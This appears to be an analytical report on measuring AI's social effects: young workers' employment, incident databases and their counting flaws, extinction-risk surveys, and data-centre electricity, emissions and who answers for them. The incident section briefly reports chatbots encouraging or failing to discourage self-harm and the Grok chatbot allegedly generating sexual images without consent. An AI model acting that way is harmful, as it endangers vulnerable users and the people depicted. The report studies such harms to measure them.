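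The American evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), which used monthly records from ADP, a large payroll company, to compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI. The paper's first version found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the most exposed occupations relative to the least exposed, after accounting for shocks that hit a whole employer, such as a fall in sales. Older workers in the same occupations did not see a similar decline.

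In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers and software developers, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average. But their earnings and hours hardly changed compared with those of other workers, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects of more than about 1%.

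The two results are compatible even if AI has the same effect in both countries. The main Danish results average over workers of all ages, so a loss limited to the youngest could largely disappear in them. They also concern people who already had jobs, while much of the American decline could come from employers hiring fewer beginners. And the Danish data ended earlier, before the AI tools of 2025 were available.

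The American study inferred exposure to AI from people's occupations, a weakness the Danish study avoids because its researchers knew which workers used chatbots. Higher interest rates and post-pandemic cuts at technology companies may have hurt young workers in some of the occupations the American study counted as exposed.

Software jobs show how a national total can hide a decline among younger workers. Microsoft reports that the number of American software developers rose 8.5% in 2025 to a record of about 2.2 million. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025. A minister who looked only at the total would see a boom, even if new graduates were struggling to find a first job.

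The same technology could still plausibly affect the two countries differently. The panel argues that gains from AI depend on investment in skills, how employers organize work, and labour-market institutions, all of which differ between Denmark and the United States. But these two studies don't prove that the effects differ. Murugan and colleagues avoided comparing wages or employment across countries because they considered the data insufficient. A good test would apply the American method to Danish payroll records for the same age groups and months.

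### Who should answer for a foreign model

The United Nations panel finds that most member states depend on AI systems they "cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context". A government in that position could argue that it shouldn't be held responsible for what those systems do.

That argument is convincing for some harms. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in Khmer because its developer hardly tested it in Khmer, Cambodia's government could not have fixed the model, only warned people or restricted the service. Developers also influence how many people in a country use AI. Microsoft links the surge in South Korea, from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 37.1% in early 2026, partly to GPT-5's much better Korean. Improving the model's Korean was OpenAI's decision, although Korean employers and officials may also have contributed to the surge.

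The argument is much weaker when the government chooses to use the model. Suppose a welfare agency uses a foreign model to reject applications, with no human check and no right of appeal. The developer may be responsible for errors in the model, but the agency decided to let those errors take away people's income. If the agency couldn't inspect the model, it had a reason not to let the model make final decisions. A small country can set that limit without an AI industry of its own.

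Employers and governments can also improve how they prepare people to use AI without a developer's permission. Goron reports that 63% of Irish workers used AI tools at work in 2026, but only 40% of those surveyed said they had enough training or guidance.

A high rate of use is therefore poor evidence of how much a government controls. Microsoft's 73.3% figure for the United Arab Emirates would be the same whether officials had put chatbots into every public office or residents had downloaded them on their own. Assigning responsibility by rate of use would also hold a country more responsible when its pupils use AI to study, which is a relatively common use in developing economies, according to ETN.

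Some countries may be affected by AI that neither their companies nor their people use. Tajikistan's exposure score is low, at 0.22, and Microsoft puts its rate of AI use at 6.1%, the same as Afghanistan's and Turkmenistan's. But money sent home by Tajiks abroad equalled 47.9% of the country's economic output in 2024, and most of it comes from Russia, which has an exposure score of 0.30. Murugan and colleagues calculate that including this income raises Tajikistan's score to 0.30.

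That adjustment may be too large, because it assumes that migrants hold the average Russian job. Many Tajiks in Russia work in construction, where AI can do much less of the work than in an office. Still, if AI did reduce their earnings, it would be because of decisions made by Russian employers and foreign developers, and Tajikistan's government would have had almost no say.

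## Incident counts and the people who are harmed

Surveys usually count incidents to measure how many people AI harms, which adoption rates don't show. The World Internet Conference, an international body based in Beijing, published a chart in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) in which AI incidents worldwide rise from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The data come from the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor.

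The AI Incident Database lists only 233 incidents for 2024, so the two totals for that year differ by a factor of about 34. The two projects collect different things in different ways, and neither total is an estimate of how many people AI has harmed.

### From news articles to incidents

The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on Event Registry, a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those covering the same occurrence into one "event". About 1,000 of these events a day concern AI. A small language model removes events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The models then label the individual articles, and the event gets the most common label. Another model writes a summary and fills in details such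 as the country and the type of harm. Finally, the system looks for similar events already in the monitor and merges duplicates.

The OECD defines an incident as an event that involves actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. Of 17 entries from the first two days of December 2026 in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, eight were incidents and nine were hazards. Seven of the nine hazards were only warnings, such as the Greek prime minister's talk to Greek students about deepfakes. A total that includes hazards therefore partly measures how often prominent people publicly warn about AI.

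Human editors review each submission to the AI Incident Database. Stanford HAI considers its records higher in quality, but notes that the process is slower and favours English-language media and highly visible cases. The aviation industry's success with incident reporting inspired the project, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), and it is meant mainly for product managers, risk officers and engineers. They may find a few hundred well-described failures more useful than thousands of brief entries.

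Even when hazards are left out, the OECD's monitor records far more incidents than the AI Incident Database. The OECD's monitor averaged 326 incidents a month in the six months to January 2026. A roundup by the AI Incident Database (2026) lists 148 new entries for May, June and July 2026, or about 49 a month.

### Why the 7,900 doesn't fit newer figures

Stanford HAI's chart of the OECD data peaks at 435 incidents in January 2026. Twelve months at that peak would total 5,220, so the chart is inconsistent with 7,900 incidents in 2024. In early December 2026, the OECD monitor listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards for all years. If 7,900 of them dated from 2024, that year would account for 40% of the total.

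The most likely explanation is that the World Internet Conference's figure includes hazards and comes mostly from a method that the OECD replaced in November 2024. The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes that method, in which a model searched English-language news for sentences that linked two named things in an AI incident, such as Tesla and its Autopilot. The definition of AI was broad enough to cover even simple statistical credit scoring. In tests, about 11% of the cases the model flagged were not AI incidents.

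The OECD has been reclassifying older entries with its new method, so totals for past years can change. Adding a recent OECD figure to the end of the conference's chart would probably make incidents appear to fall when they had not.

### More harm or more news

A count can also rise without any change in method. In simplified form, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, break it down like this:

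recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm recorded

A twentyfold rise like the one in the conference's chart could come from five times as much use and four times as much reporting, with no change in how dangerous each use is. It could also come from AI becoming much more harmful, and the chart fits both explanations equally well.

Both databases show growth, but at different rates. The conference's figures imply growth of about 80% a year from 2019 to 2024. Booth (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024.

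The OECD's analysis suggests that news coverage explains much of the increase. In a talk in Singapore in January, the OECD (2026) reported that incidents were rising in number but stable relative to all AI news events. By December, the OECD reported on its website that incidents had fallen as a share of AI news. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) also sorts the coverage into 14 themes and finds that some are gaining attention relative to the rest, while others are losing it.

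AI news is a questionable denominator, though, because it includes coverage of share prices and product launches, which can grow without affecting anyone's safety. If the number of people harmed doubled while the amount of AI news tripled, incidents would make up a smaller share of the news.

Mengesha and colleagues propose starting from a narrow question and dividing harm by exposure, the number of opportunities for that harm to occur. Their example is about Americans who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They ask how many of these conversations each year involve a chatbot encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it.

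A search of the AI Incident Database found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The researchers estimated that the two entries represented two cases of harm and the twelve between 10,014 and 110,025. Six of the twelve were about individual people and three about safety tests. The other three each covered many people, and one of these drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. While entries rose sixfold, estimated cases rose at least 5,000-fold. Much of that increase may reflect OpenAI's decision to publish a number, since similar conversations could have gone uncounted in 2024.

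After estimating harm and exposure, the researchers compare how fast each is growing. They call a problem "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure are both rising, and "mitigating" if exposure is rising but harm per exposure is falling, because existing safeguards may be working. The number of victims can still grow when a problem is "mitigating", so a crisis hotline planning its staffing needs the total, while a regulator judging a chatbot's design should look at harm per exposure.

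### One settlement, field by field

To be useful for assigning responsibility, an incident record must identify at least the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties, the place and the type of harm. The OECD has published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, but a monitor that relies on news articles can fill in only what journalists have reported.

One entry from 2 December 2026 concerns the American company Anthropic, which used about 500,000 pirated books to train its Claude model. The books included work by the Croatian author Kristian Novak. Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement, about $3,000 per book.

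| Field | OECD monitor | What a fuller record could add |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic, named in the title | Based in the United States |
| Deployer | No separate entry | Anthropic itself; the copying came before any deployment |
| Harmed parties | "Workers" and "Business" | Authors and publishers, listed by country |
| Place | United States | Croatia and other rights holders' countries |
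| Type of harm | "Economic/Property" | Copyright infringement, with the amount paid |
| Date | 2 December 2026 | Dates of the copying and the settlement |

The date is misleading because the settlement was already more than a year old. The monitor adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. An article about Novak's part in the case probably created a second entry for the same settlement.

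The country listed for each incident is no more reliable. On the same day, the monitor added a lawsuit by Icecat, a Dutch data company that wants €155 million from OpenAI for allegedly copying its product database. Both cases involve an American developer and a European rights holder, but the monitor lists one under the United States and the other under the Netherlands. A national total would therefore mix countries where developers are based with countries where people say they were harmed. The monitor also classifies Icecat's claim as actual harm, although the company had only just filed its suit.

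In both cases the developer also runs the model, so only two countries are involved. A scam like the United Nations panel's East African example could have a developer in the United States, criminals in a second country and victims in a third. The monitor's entries show one country at most, so any national count would omit at least two of the three.

A deployer field matters most when someone deliberately misuses a model. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites a count of 370 incidents in 2025, of which 211 (57%) involved malicious actors. The paper also warns that it may be unclear whether to attribute an incident to the AI system or to its user, owner or manufacturer. A label such as "malicious actor" also doesn't show whether the developer could have prevented the misuse.

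Severity would be a natural sixth field, but experts disagree about it. For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The pilot was small and the reviewers had only incomplete news reports. Still, adding up severity scores across thousands of incidents would not yet give a trustworthy total.

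### Whose harms reach the databases

The records come disproportionately from a few countries. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that three countries account for 60% of the incidents in AIAAIC, another large database. In the AI Incident Database, most cases involve systems from American companies, and the newspapers that supply the most reports are American or European.

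The OECD's newer method covers several languages and is meant to balance news outlets across countries. Even so, six of the 17 December entries were filed under the United States, and none under a country in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or Latin America. Two days of entries don't prove much, but the pattern fits the other findings.

A country with few recorded incidents may have little AI-related harm, or it may have few journalists reporting that harm in a language the database covers. Models give unsafe answers more readily in poorly covered languages, so the second explanation is plausible for many countries. Mengesha and colleagues add that databases built from news record sudden, dramatic events more often than slow or diffuse harm. For example, local news may report on a Kenyan shopkeeper who loses her savings to a chatbot scam, but it almost certainly won't report on a thousand people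 who each get slightly worse medical advice.

Sexual deepfakes show how hard it can be to count a particular group of victims. The United Nations panel finds that AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "deepfake-enabled sexual violence" are circulating more often online and disproportionately harm women and children. The World Internet Conference cites a 118% rise in deepfake activity in 2024, but that figure covers all deepfakes, including those used for fraud, so it doesn't show how many more women were targeted.

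The OECD's data from before November 2024 would not have helped much either. The old list of affected groups included consumers, workers, businesses, researchers, governments and minorities, but had no category for women or children. In tests, the model that assigned these groups scored only 67 out of 100 on that task and 57 on the type of harm.

The current monitor has both categories but applies them unevenly. It tagged a fake romantic photo of two South Korean actors, a man and a woman, with "Women" and "Workers". It tagged a fake photo of an Egyptian actress in poor health with "General public" alone. Another entry covers a lawsuit by New Mexico's justice department against Elon Musk, his company xAI and the social network X. The suit alleges that the Grok chatbot generated child sexual abuse material and other sexual images of people without their consent. The entry is tagged "Children"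 and "General public", so a search for incidents affecting women would miss it even if some of the victims were women.

The New Mexico lawsuit is also a single entry, however many people appear in the images. Victims who never go to the police or the press aren't counted, and shame probably keeps many of them silent. Police records, helpline statistics and surveys would give a better estimate of how many women are affected. Mengesha and colleagues note that such specialized sources tend to be more representative than news databases, though they don't exist for every type of harm.

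### Risk to everyone at once

On 2 December 2026, the OECD's monitor also recorded a warning by Elon Musk that AI could lead to human extinction. The entry lists the harm type as "Physical (death)" and the affected group as "General public", and it adds one to the total, just as the entry for the Egyptian actress's photo does. A count of past incidents cannot measure a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

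Researchers often pool experts' probability estimates instead. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* drew on research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute to give more specific scenarios and forecasts.

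Like other aggregate figures, a pooled probability loses information. If five experts answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 13%. Yet one expert considers the danger almost negligible and another thinks it is as likely as not. A government that sees only the median might think the experts broadly agree.

Pooling hides disagreement among experts, but it doesn't follow that the risk itself differs between countries. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) uses a standard definition of global catastrophic risk as the potential for serious damage to human wellbeing worldwide. In the extreme case of extinction, everyone would die, so a person in Togo faces exactly the same risk as a person in California. Togo's small population is no reason to assign it a small share of the risk.

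Protection is also hard to divide. A country can screen its own hospitals' software, but it can't protect its people from extinction if a developer elsewhere loses control of a powerful system. Abungu and colleagues quote a warning by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman that AI governance is only as good as the worst-governed country, company or technology. On this view, the relevant figure is the world total, as it is for carbon dioxide in the air.

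That argument is very strong for extinction but weaker for lesser catastrophes, where local conditions affect who survives. In a simple invented example, AI has some chance of causing extinction and a separate 4% chance of helping someone to start a pandemic. The pandemic would kill 1% of people in country A, which has good hospitals, and 5% in country B, which doesn't. Each person's risk of death is roughly

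chance of extinction + 4% × share of the country's people killed by the pandemic

If the chance of extinction is 1%, the risk is 1.04% in A and 1.2% in B, so dividing the total by country adds little. If the chance of extinction is 0.01%, the risk is 0.05% in A and 0.21% in B, about four times as high. The usefulness of a national breakdown therefore depends heavily on how likely extinction is compared with catastrophes that some people survive, and experts disagree widely about the chance of extinction.

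Countries also differ in their ability to respond. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that 14 took part in international mechanisms such as sharing evaluation protocols. Only seven had arrangements for warning other countries about risks, sharing cases and holding joint exercises. About a fifth had stable arrangements for reducing risks and controlling how AI systems are deployed. A government without such arrangements would probably learn of a dangerous system later and have fewer ways to limit the damage.

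A country can improve its resilience without building frontier models. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a proposed way to measure resilience to advanced AI, uses Australia as an example. Australia is not a frontier developer and has no binding law covering AI in general. About half of Australians use AI at least semi-regularly, compared with an average of 66% across 47 countries. Lower use may reduce some everyday risks, but it would not protect Australians from an engineered virus.

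Even if an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, responsibility for it can be divided among countries, because some have more influence over the outcome than others. Abungu and colleagues reject the assumption that countries of the Global South are bystanders. They argue that India or Singapore, for example, could influence the outcome by regulating data centres used to train advanced models. Some countries also have developers who could adapt powerful open models, or workers whose ratings help to train new ones. Many have experience of shaping international rules.

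### What the 2026 Safety Report left out

The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition left them out to concentrate on frontier risks. Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the scope after extensive consultation, both because rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high and to complement other work, including that of the United Nations panel.

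This is a reasonable division of labour. The UN panel's first report has sections on human rights and on environmental effects, and having a second group of experts repeat that work might add little. But anyone who treats the Safety Report as a complete survey of AI risks will miss a good deal of the harm that people are already reporting. Two of the eight incidents in the OECD's December sample were copyright cases, which would fall outside the report's narrower scope. A third was a cyberattack on an internet provider that exposed customers' private data, which would still fit because the scope includes cybersecurity.

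Despite its narrower scope, the 2026 edition still covers some harms to individuals, such as AI-generated scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent. Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases of these harms but little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

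## Data-centre electricity: global totals and local burdens

The 2026 Safety Report left out environmental effects, among other subjects, and most of these effects start with electricity use. The most widely cited totals come from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* estimates that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025. In April 2026 the agency expected this to reach 950 TWh by 2030, about 3% of world electricity demand. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the November outlook had projected 1,000 TWh, with AI facilities accounting for about 75% of the increase.

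The totals include data centres that stream films and run bank accounts, so AI's share has to be estimated. If AI accounts for three quarters of the rise from 485 to 1,000 TWh, its use grows by about 386 TWh. The April report forecast that electricity use at AI-focused data centres would triple between 2025 and 2030. Tripling adds twice the starting amount, so they would have used about 193 TWh in 2025, or roughly 40% of all data-centre electricity. The estimate is rough because it combines two forecasts that may define AI facilities differently.

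### A small share of the world and a quarter of Ireland

In its full April report, the IEA (2026) puts data centres at slightly more than 1.5% of world electricity demand in 2025. But a data centre draws power from the grid it is connected to, so spare power in Brazil can't supply one in Dublin. In a presentation for a UN telecommunications body, the IEA (2025) notes that data centres also tend to cluster, which increases the strain on local grids.

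Ireland has more than 80 data centres, mostly around Dublin. Echo.ie's *Data centres accounted for nearly one quarter of electricity consumed in Ireland* (2026) gives the official figures for 2025, in gigawatt-hours (GWh, thousandths of a TWh):

7,663 GWh used by data centres / 32,986 GWh of metered electricity ≈ 23%

Ireland's data centres used 7,663 GWh in 2025, which was 23% of the country's electricity but only 1.6% of what data centres use worldwide. ITPro's *Data centers gobbled up 23% of Ireland’s electricity supply in 2025* (2026) compares the 23% with 18% for urban households and 9% for rural ones.

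Data centres also account for a larger share of growth in electricity use than of total use. In Ireland they added 690 GWh in 2025, nearly two thirds of the national increase. In the United States they made up about half of the increase (Razzouk, 2026, *Global 2025 power demand rose as EV, data centers grew, IEA says*). Worldwide, they added about 70 TWh, or about 8% of an increase of roughly 900 TWh. A grid planner in Dublin would reasonably consider the problem more urgent than an energy minister reading the world figure would.

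Who bears the cost is disputed. A report commissioned by Friends of the Earth claimed that data centres add €90 a year to the average Irish household's bill, according to The Irish Times' *Data centres account for almost one quarter of Irish electricity usage* (2026). In response, the enterprise minister called the expansion of data centres a "strategic opportunity". According to the IEA, the effect on prices depends on the grid. New demand can force expensive investment that raises everyone's bills if supply is tight, but a large, steady customer can lower bills by sharing the fixed costs of power stations that are partly idle.

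Ireland's regulator effectively stopped new grid connections for data centres in 2021 and began allowing them again, with conditions, in late 2025. A large new data centre must provide enough flexible generation to cover its whole demand. Within six years, at least 80% of its annual electricity must also come from new, unsubsidized renewable projects.

Elsewhere, the problem comes mostly from planned data centres. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres in the United Kingdom could together need 50 gigawatts (GW), 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand. The IEA's November outlook found that planned capacity in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland far exceeds the peak demand that their grids can now support, though the IEA doesn't expect all of that capacity to be built. *Environmental and Economic Implications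 of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) cites a forecast from EPRI, an electricity research institute, that data centres will use 9% to 17% of all US electricity by 2030.

### An inventory of AI facilities

In *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026) investigated where the AI share of this electricity goes. They gathered public records on 9,946 data centres of all kinds and found 181 with direct evidence of AI equipment or AI-specific use. They then used a machine-learning model to identify features those sites tend to share, such as a large power supply, densely packed racks and liquid cooling, and turned these patterns into rules for picking out other likely AI sites.

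Borderline sites count only in part. The researchers reran the classification 5,000 times with small random changes, and a site that landed in the AI group in 60% of the runs received a weight of 0.6. For each site they then estimated

electricity = power × hours in a year × share of capacity in use × overhead for cooling

emissions = electricity × emissions per kilowatt-hour

The last term uses the local grid's emissions, and where a site has its own generators, it blends in theirs.

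For 2024, the inventory contains 13.8 GW of AI capacity, of which the United States had 9.2 GW, or 67%. These sites used 57 TWh and emitted 20.4 million tonnes of greenhouse gases, measured as the equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. For 2030, Xie and colleagues added announced expansion plans and assumed that governments keep their current policies:

| | Capacity (GW) | Electricity (TWh) | Emissions (million tonnes) | Grams per kWh |
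|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 48.5 | 250 | 68.7 | 275 |
| United States | 35.3 | 177 | 50.1 | 283 |
| China | 2.5 | 15 | 7.0 | 461 |
| United Kingdom | 1.4 | 8 | 0.7 | 86 |

The American share of capacity rises to 73%. China uses about twice as much electricity as the United Kingdom but emits ten times as much carbon, because its grid burns far more coal.

The inventory's electricity totals are less than half of what the IEA's figures imply. If AI use grew by 50% in 2025, as the agency reports, the inventory's 57 TWh would have risen to about 86 TWh, compared with the 193 TWh calculated above. The gap is similar for 2030, with 250 TWh in the inventory against about 580 TWh. An ordinary cloud data centre with a few halls of AI servers could easily be left out of the inventory, so its totals are probably closer to a minimum than to a best estimate.

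Much of the growth in emissions depends on "behind-the-meter" power, meaning gas turbines that companies install on site because a grid connection takes years. In Texas, AI sites would emit about 17 million tonnes in 2030 if the grid stayed as it is. Wind and solar power on the grid would cut that to 10 million, but the planned on-site generation would bring it back up to 16 million. If governments instead followed a path to net zero emissions by 2050, the extra emissions from on-site power in the United States would exceed those of all AI data centres in other countries combined.

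That result depends on companies doing what they have announced. The IEA found that only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects it tracks by satellite had begun clearing land or building, and that most data-centre operators would rather connect to the grid. If grid connections came sooner, the Texas figure would move back towards 10 million tonnes.

### Why China's figure may be too low

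China has only 5% of the 2030 capacity in the inventory. Epoch AI estimated from customs data that China had about 10% of the AI compute installed since 2022. Biswas, citing the IEA's November outlook in *US, China lead AI expansion*, reports that China, the United States and the European Union together hold 80% of the world's 120 GW of data-centre capacity of all kinds.

Differences in disclosure are a likely reason for the gap. A site enters the AI inventory when somebody has published evidence of its AI hardware, or enough technical detail to identify it under the inventory's rules. Xie and colleagues sensibly left sites unresolved when they found no evidence of AI, but those sites' electricity still doesn't count towards the AI total. The 2030 figures also depend on published plans, and the Federal Reserve found too little information about China's plans. American developers have reasons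 to publish, such as raising money from investors and applying for permits.

The undercount is an inference from the method, and China's share could also actually be falling, since American export rules limit the chips its companies can buy. If China will have twice the listed capacity, the world total rises to 51 GW and the American share falls only from 73% to 69%, but world emissions rise by 7 million tonnes to 75.7 million. That is above the published uncertainty range of 60.8 to 73.9 million tonnes, which accounts for factors such as how heavily companies use their sites but not for sites that nobody identified.

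### Predicting stress on regional grids

In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) forecast the electricity use of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple, then allocated it to the regions where each company was likely to build. They project that the six companies' combined use will rise from about 118 TWh in 2024 to between 239 and 295 TWh in 2030. The 2024 figure is consistent with the IEA's estimate of 110 TWh for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta.

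To choose the regions, the researchers had OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model read company reports, policy documents and news stories and predict where each firm would expand. A region that companies discussed in a positive tone got a higher probability. For each region they then calculated a Power Stress Index:

stress = data-centre electricity demand / regional electricity supply

The researchers treat 0.25 as the point where a region may need dedicated power lines or extra capacity for peak hours. Ireland's value is near 0.5 in 2030, and Oregon's is above 0.25. Virginia, Nebraska and Washington are between 0.20 and 0.30, while Texas, Japan and Australia stay below 0.10.

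The company totals depend heavily on the assumption that electricity use at existing sites grows by 10% a year. This growth alone raises the six firms' use from 118 to 209 TWh, so between 71% and 87% of the 2030 total does not depend on the language model's predictions of new sites. One of the researchers works at Meta, one of the six firms.

The index is also somewhat unclear. The results describe the denominator as generation capacity, which is the most a region's power stations can produce at one moment, but the method uses terawatt-hours generated over a year. A region can have plenty of electricity over the year and still run short on a hot August evening, so an annual ratio is a weak predictor of blackouts.

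The forecast for Ireland looks high. If data centres' electricity use there kept growing by 10% a year and everyone else's by 2%, as in 2025, data centres would use about 31% of the country's electricity in 2030. Getting close to half would require much faster growth, though the end of the moratorium makes some acceleration plausible. Earlier forecasts for Ireland were too high. According to ITPro, the IEA once expected data centres to reach a third of national consumption by 2026.

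The forecast of low stress in Texas may be too optimistic. The two largest Texan campuses in the inventory by Xie and colleagues, Fermi America's Project Matador and Crusoe's Stargate site in Abilene, belong to companies that aren't among Chen's six companies. Texas generates so much electricity that the annual index might stay near 0.10 even with those campuses included. But the IEA's warning about Texas concerns peak demand, which the index doesn't measure.

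Oregon shows why grid stress and emissions need separate figures. It is one of the most strained regions in the Chen study. But state law is pushing Oregon's electricity suppliers away from fossil fuels, so Xie and colleagues expect emissions from its AI data centres to fall by about half by 2030, even as the centres' electricity use nearly doubles.

### National AI projects in the Global South

Several developing countries want their own data centres so that they depend less on foreign companies. In *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty*, Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026) calculated how much water and electricity one such project would use and the emissions it would produce. They modelled a hypothetical cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which needs 1.31 megawatts for the computers, in four countries. For comparison, they also calculated its emissions in Oregon and Sweden.

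The calculation assumes that the whole site uses 1.8 times as much electricity as its computers, which is typical of company data centres in hot climates. That makes 2.35 megawatts, or about 20,600 megawatt-hours a year. In Bangladesh, each megawatt-hour causes about 0.696 tonnes of carbon dioxide:

20,600 × 0.696 ≈ 14,300 tonnes a year

| Location | Grams of CO₂ per kWh | Tonnes of CO₂ a year | Cooling water, million litres a year |
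|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 696 | 14,330 | 32.0 |
| India | 670 | 13,795 | 22.9 |
| United Arab Emirates | 468 | 9,624 | 34.3 |
| Kenya | 95 | 1,964 | 13.7 |
| Oregon | 80 | 1,647 | – |
| Sweden | 20 | 412 | – |

The same computing causes seven times the emissions in Bangladesh as in Kenya, which gets most of its electricity from geothermal, hydro and wind power. The water figures assume that data centres are cooled by evaporating water. In the United Arab Emirates, immersing the chips in a cooling liquid instead would cut water use from 34.3 million litres to 0.57 million.

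All of these numbers are modelled estimates. Syed and colleagues call their power estimates a lower bound, but they assume that every machine draws its maximum rated power all year, which a real cluster would rarely do. The absolute figures are therefore more likely to be too high than too low. The ranking of countries is more reliable, because the differences between grids are much larger than any plausible error in the power estimate.

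A single cluster of this size would add little to water demand in the Emirates. Its 34.3 million litres would supply fewer than 190 people for a year at the country's average use of over 500 litres per person a day. The five-gigawatt campus planned for Abu Dhabi, however, would need about 2,100 times as much power, in a country where desalination provides 42% of drinking water. Desalination takes a lot of energy, so each litre of cooling water adds to the emissions.

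In Bangladesh, the main concern is where to build data centres. More than a fifth of the country floods in an average year, and its power supply is unreliable. The draft national AI policy calls for central purchasing of AI chips but, according to Syed and colleagues, doesn't address where the data centres should go or how the grid would handle the load. They recommend that countries in this position adapt small existing models, which they estimate takes about 40,000 times less energy than training a frontier model. A country that needs a health chatbot in Bengali may get most of what it wants that way, though it would still depend on whoever made the original model.

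### Four ways to charge for one cluster

The Bangladeshi cluster can serve as a test case for assigning responsibility for data-centre emissions. Suppose an American cloud company owns it and a French developer rents all of it. Users in Germany account for 60% of the computing, users in India for 30% and users in Bangladesh for 10%. The cluster emits 14,330 tonnes under every rule, but the rules assign those emissions to different parties.

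| Rule | Who pays, in tonnes | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Host country | Bangladesh 14,330 | Cleaning up the grid, or turning data centres away |
| Owner | American cloud company 14,330 | Building on clean grids, or selling sites on dirty ones |
| Developer | French developer 14,330 | Efficient models, and renting where power is clean |
| Users' countries | Germany 8,598; India 4,299; Bangladesh 1,433 | Using AI less, wherever it runs |

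The host rule makes Bangladesh responsible for computing that mostly serves people abroad. Its advantage is that only the host government controls such things as the fuel its power stations burn and the conditions for a grid connection. That control has limits, however. Texas would be responsible for 16 million tonnes in 2030 even though its grid had become much cleaner, because companies had chosen to burn gas on site.

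Attributing emissions to a data centre's owner assigns responsibility to the party that usually chooses the location. But the owner's total depends on the accounting method. Data-centre companies have signed contracts for renewable power equal to almost half of the sector's current consumption. Some accounting methods let a company subtract these purchases, so an owner with enough contracts could report emissions near zero even if gas-fired power stations in Bangladesh supplied its electricity. Xie and colleagues avoid this by counting the local grid's emissions and ignoring reductions that exist only in contracts.

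An owner rule would also assign almost no electricity use to OpenAI, since it rents nearly all its chips. The developer rule corrects that and gives the French company a reason to make its models more efficient. It works less well when several customers share a site, because someone has to divide the electricity use among them and only the owner has the records.

The argument for the user rule is that people in Germany get most of the benefit, but the rule mostly punishes or rewards them for the developer's choice of data centre. If the developer moves the work to Sweden, where the cluster emits 412 tonnes, Germany's share drops from 8,598 tonnes to 247, although no German has done anything differently. Users can't choose the data centre and rarely know which one handles their requests.

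The strongest candidate for responsibility is therefore whoever chose the site and its power supply. That is often the owner, but a developer that commissions a whole campus may have made that choice. The host would keep a separate duty to clean up its grid. Assigning the full 14,330 tonnes to each of the four parties would count the same emissions four times, for a total of 57,320 tonnes, so any mixture of the rules needs shares that add up to one.

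For now, only the host rule is easy to apply, so a government that charges for what it can measure will end up charging the host. Xie and colleagues could not calculate totals by company because ownership and control of generators were "not consistently observable". *Certificates without Electrons* (2026), a study of AI's effect on electricity systems, links models to companies, companies to data centres, and data centres to the areas that electric utilities serve. It counts a utility as affected if at least one AI data centre operates in its area. This method is enough to compare regions, but it doesn't show how many tonnes of emissions any one model causes.

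### What companies have to disclose

Big technology companies' annual sustainability reports leave large gaps. The IEA's figure of 110 TWh for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta covers 2024, and the companies had published nothing for 2025 when the agency completed its April report. For Amazon's cloud business, the analysts had to estimate electricity use from water use. The four companies used only about a quarter of data-centre electricity in 2024, and company-wide totals don't show which grid supplied the power or how much of it AI used.

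Developers have recently disclosed more about how much energy a single request uses. The IEA calculates that if simple AI text queries replaced all conventional internet searches, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of data-centre consumption. But generating a video or running an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a text query. The energy used by one query is therefore little help in estimating the total without the number of requests of each kind.

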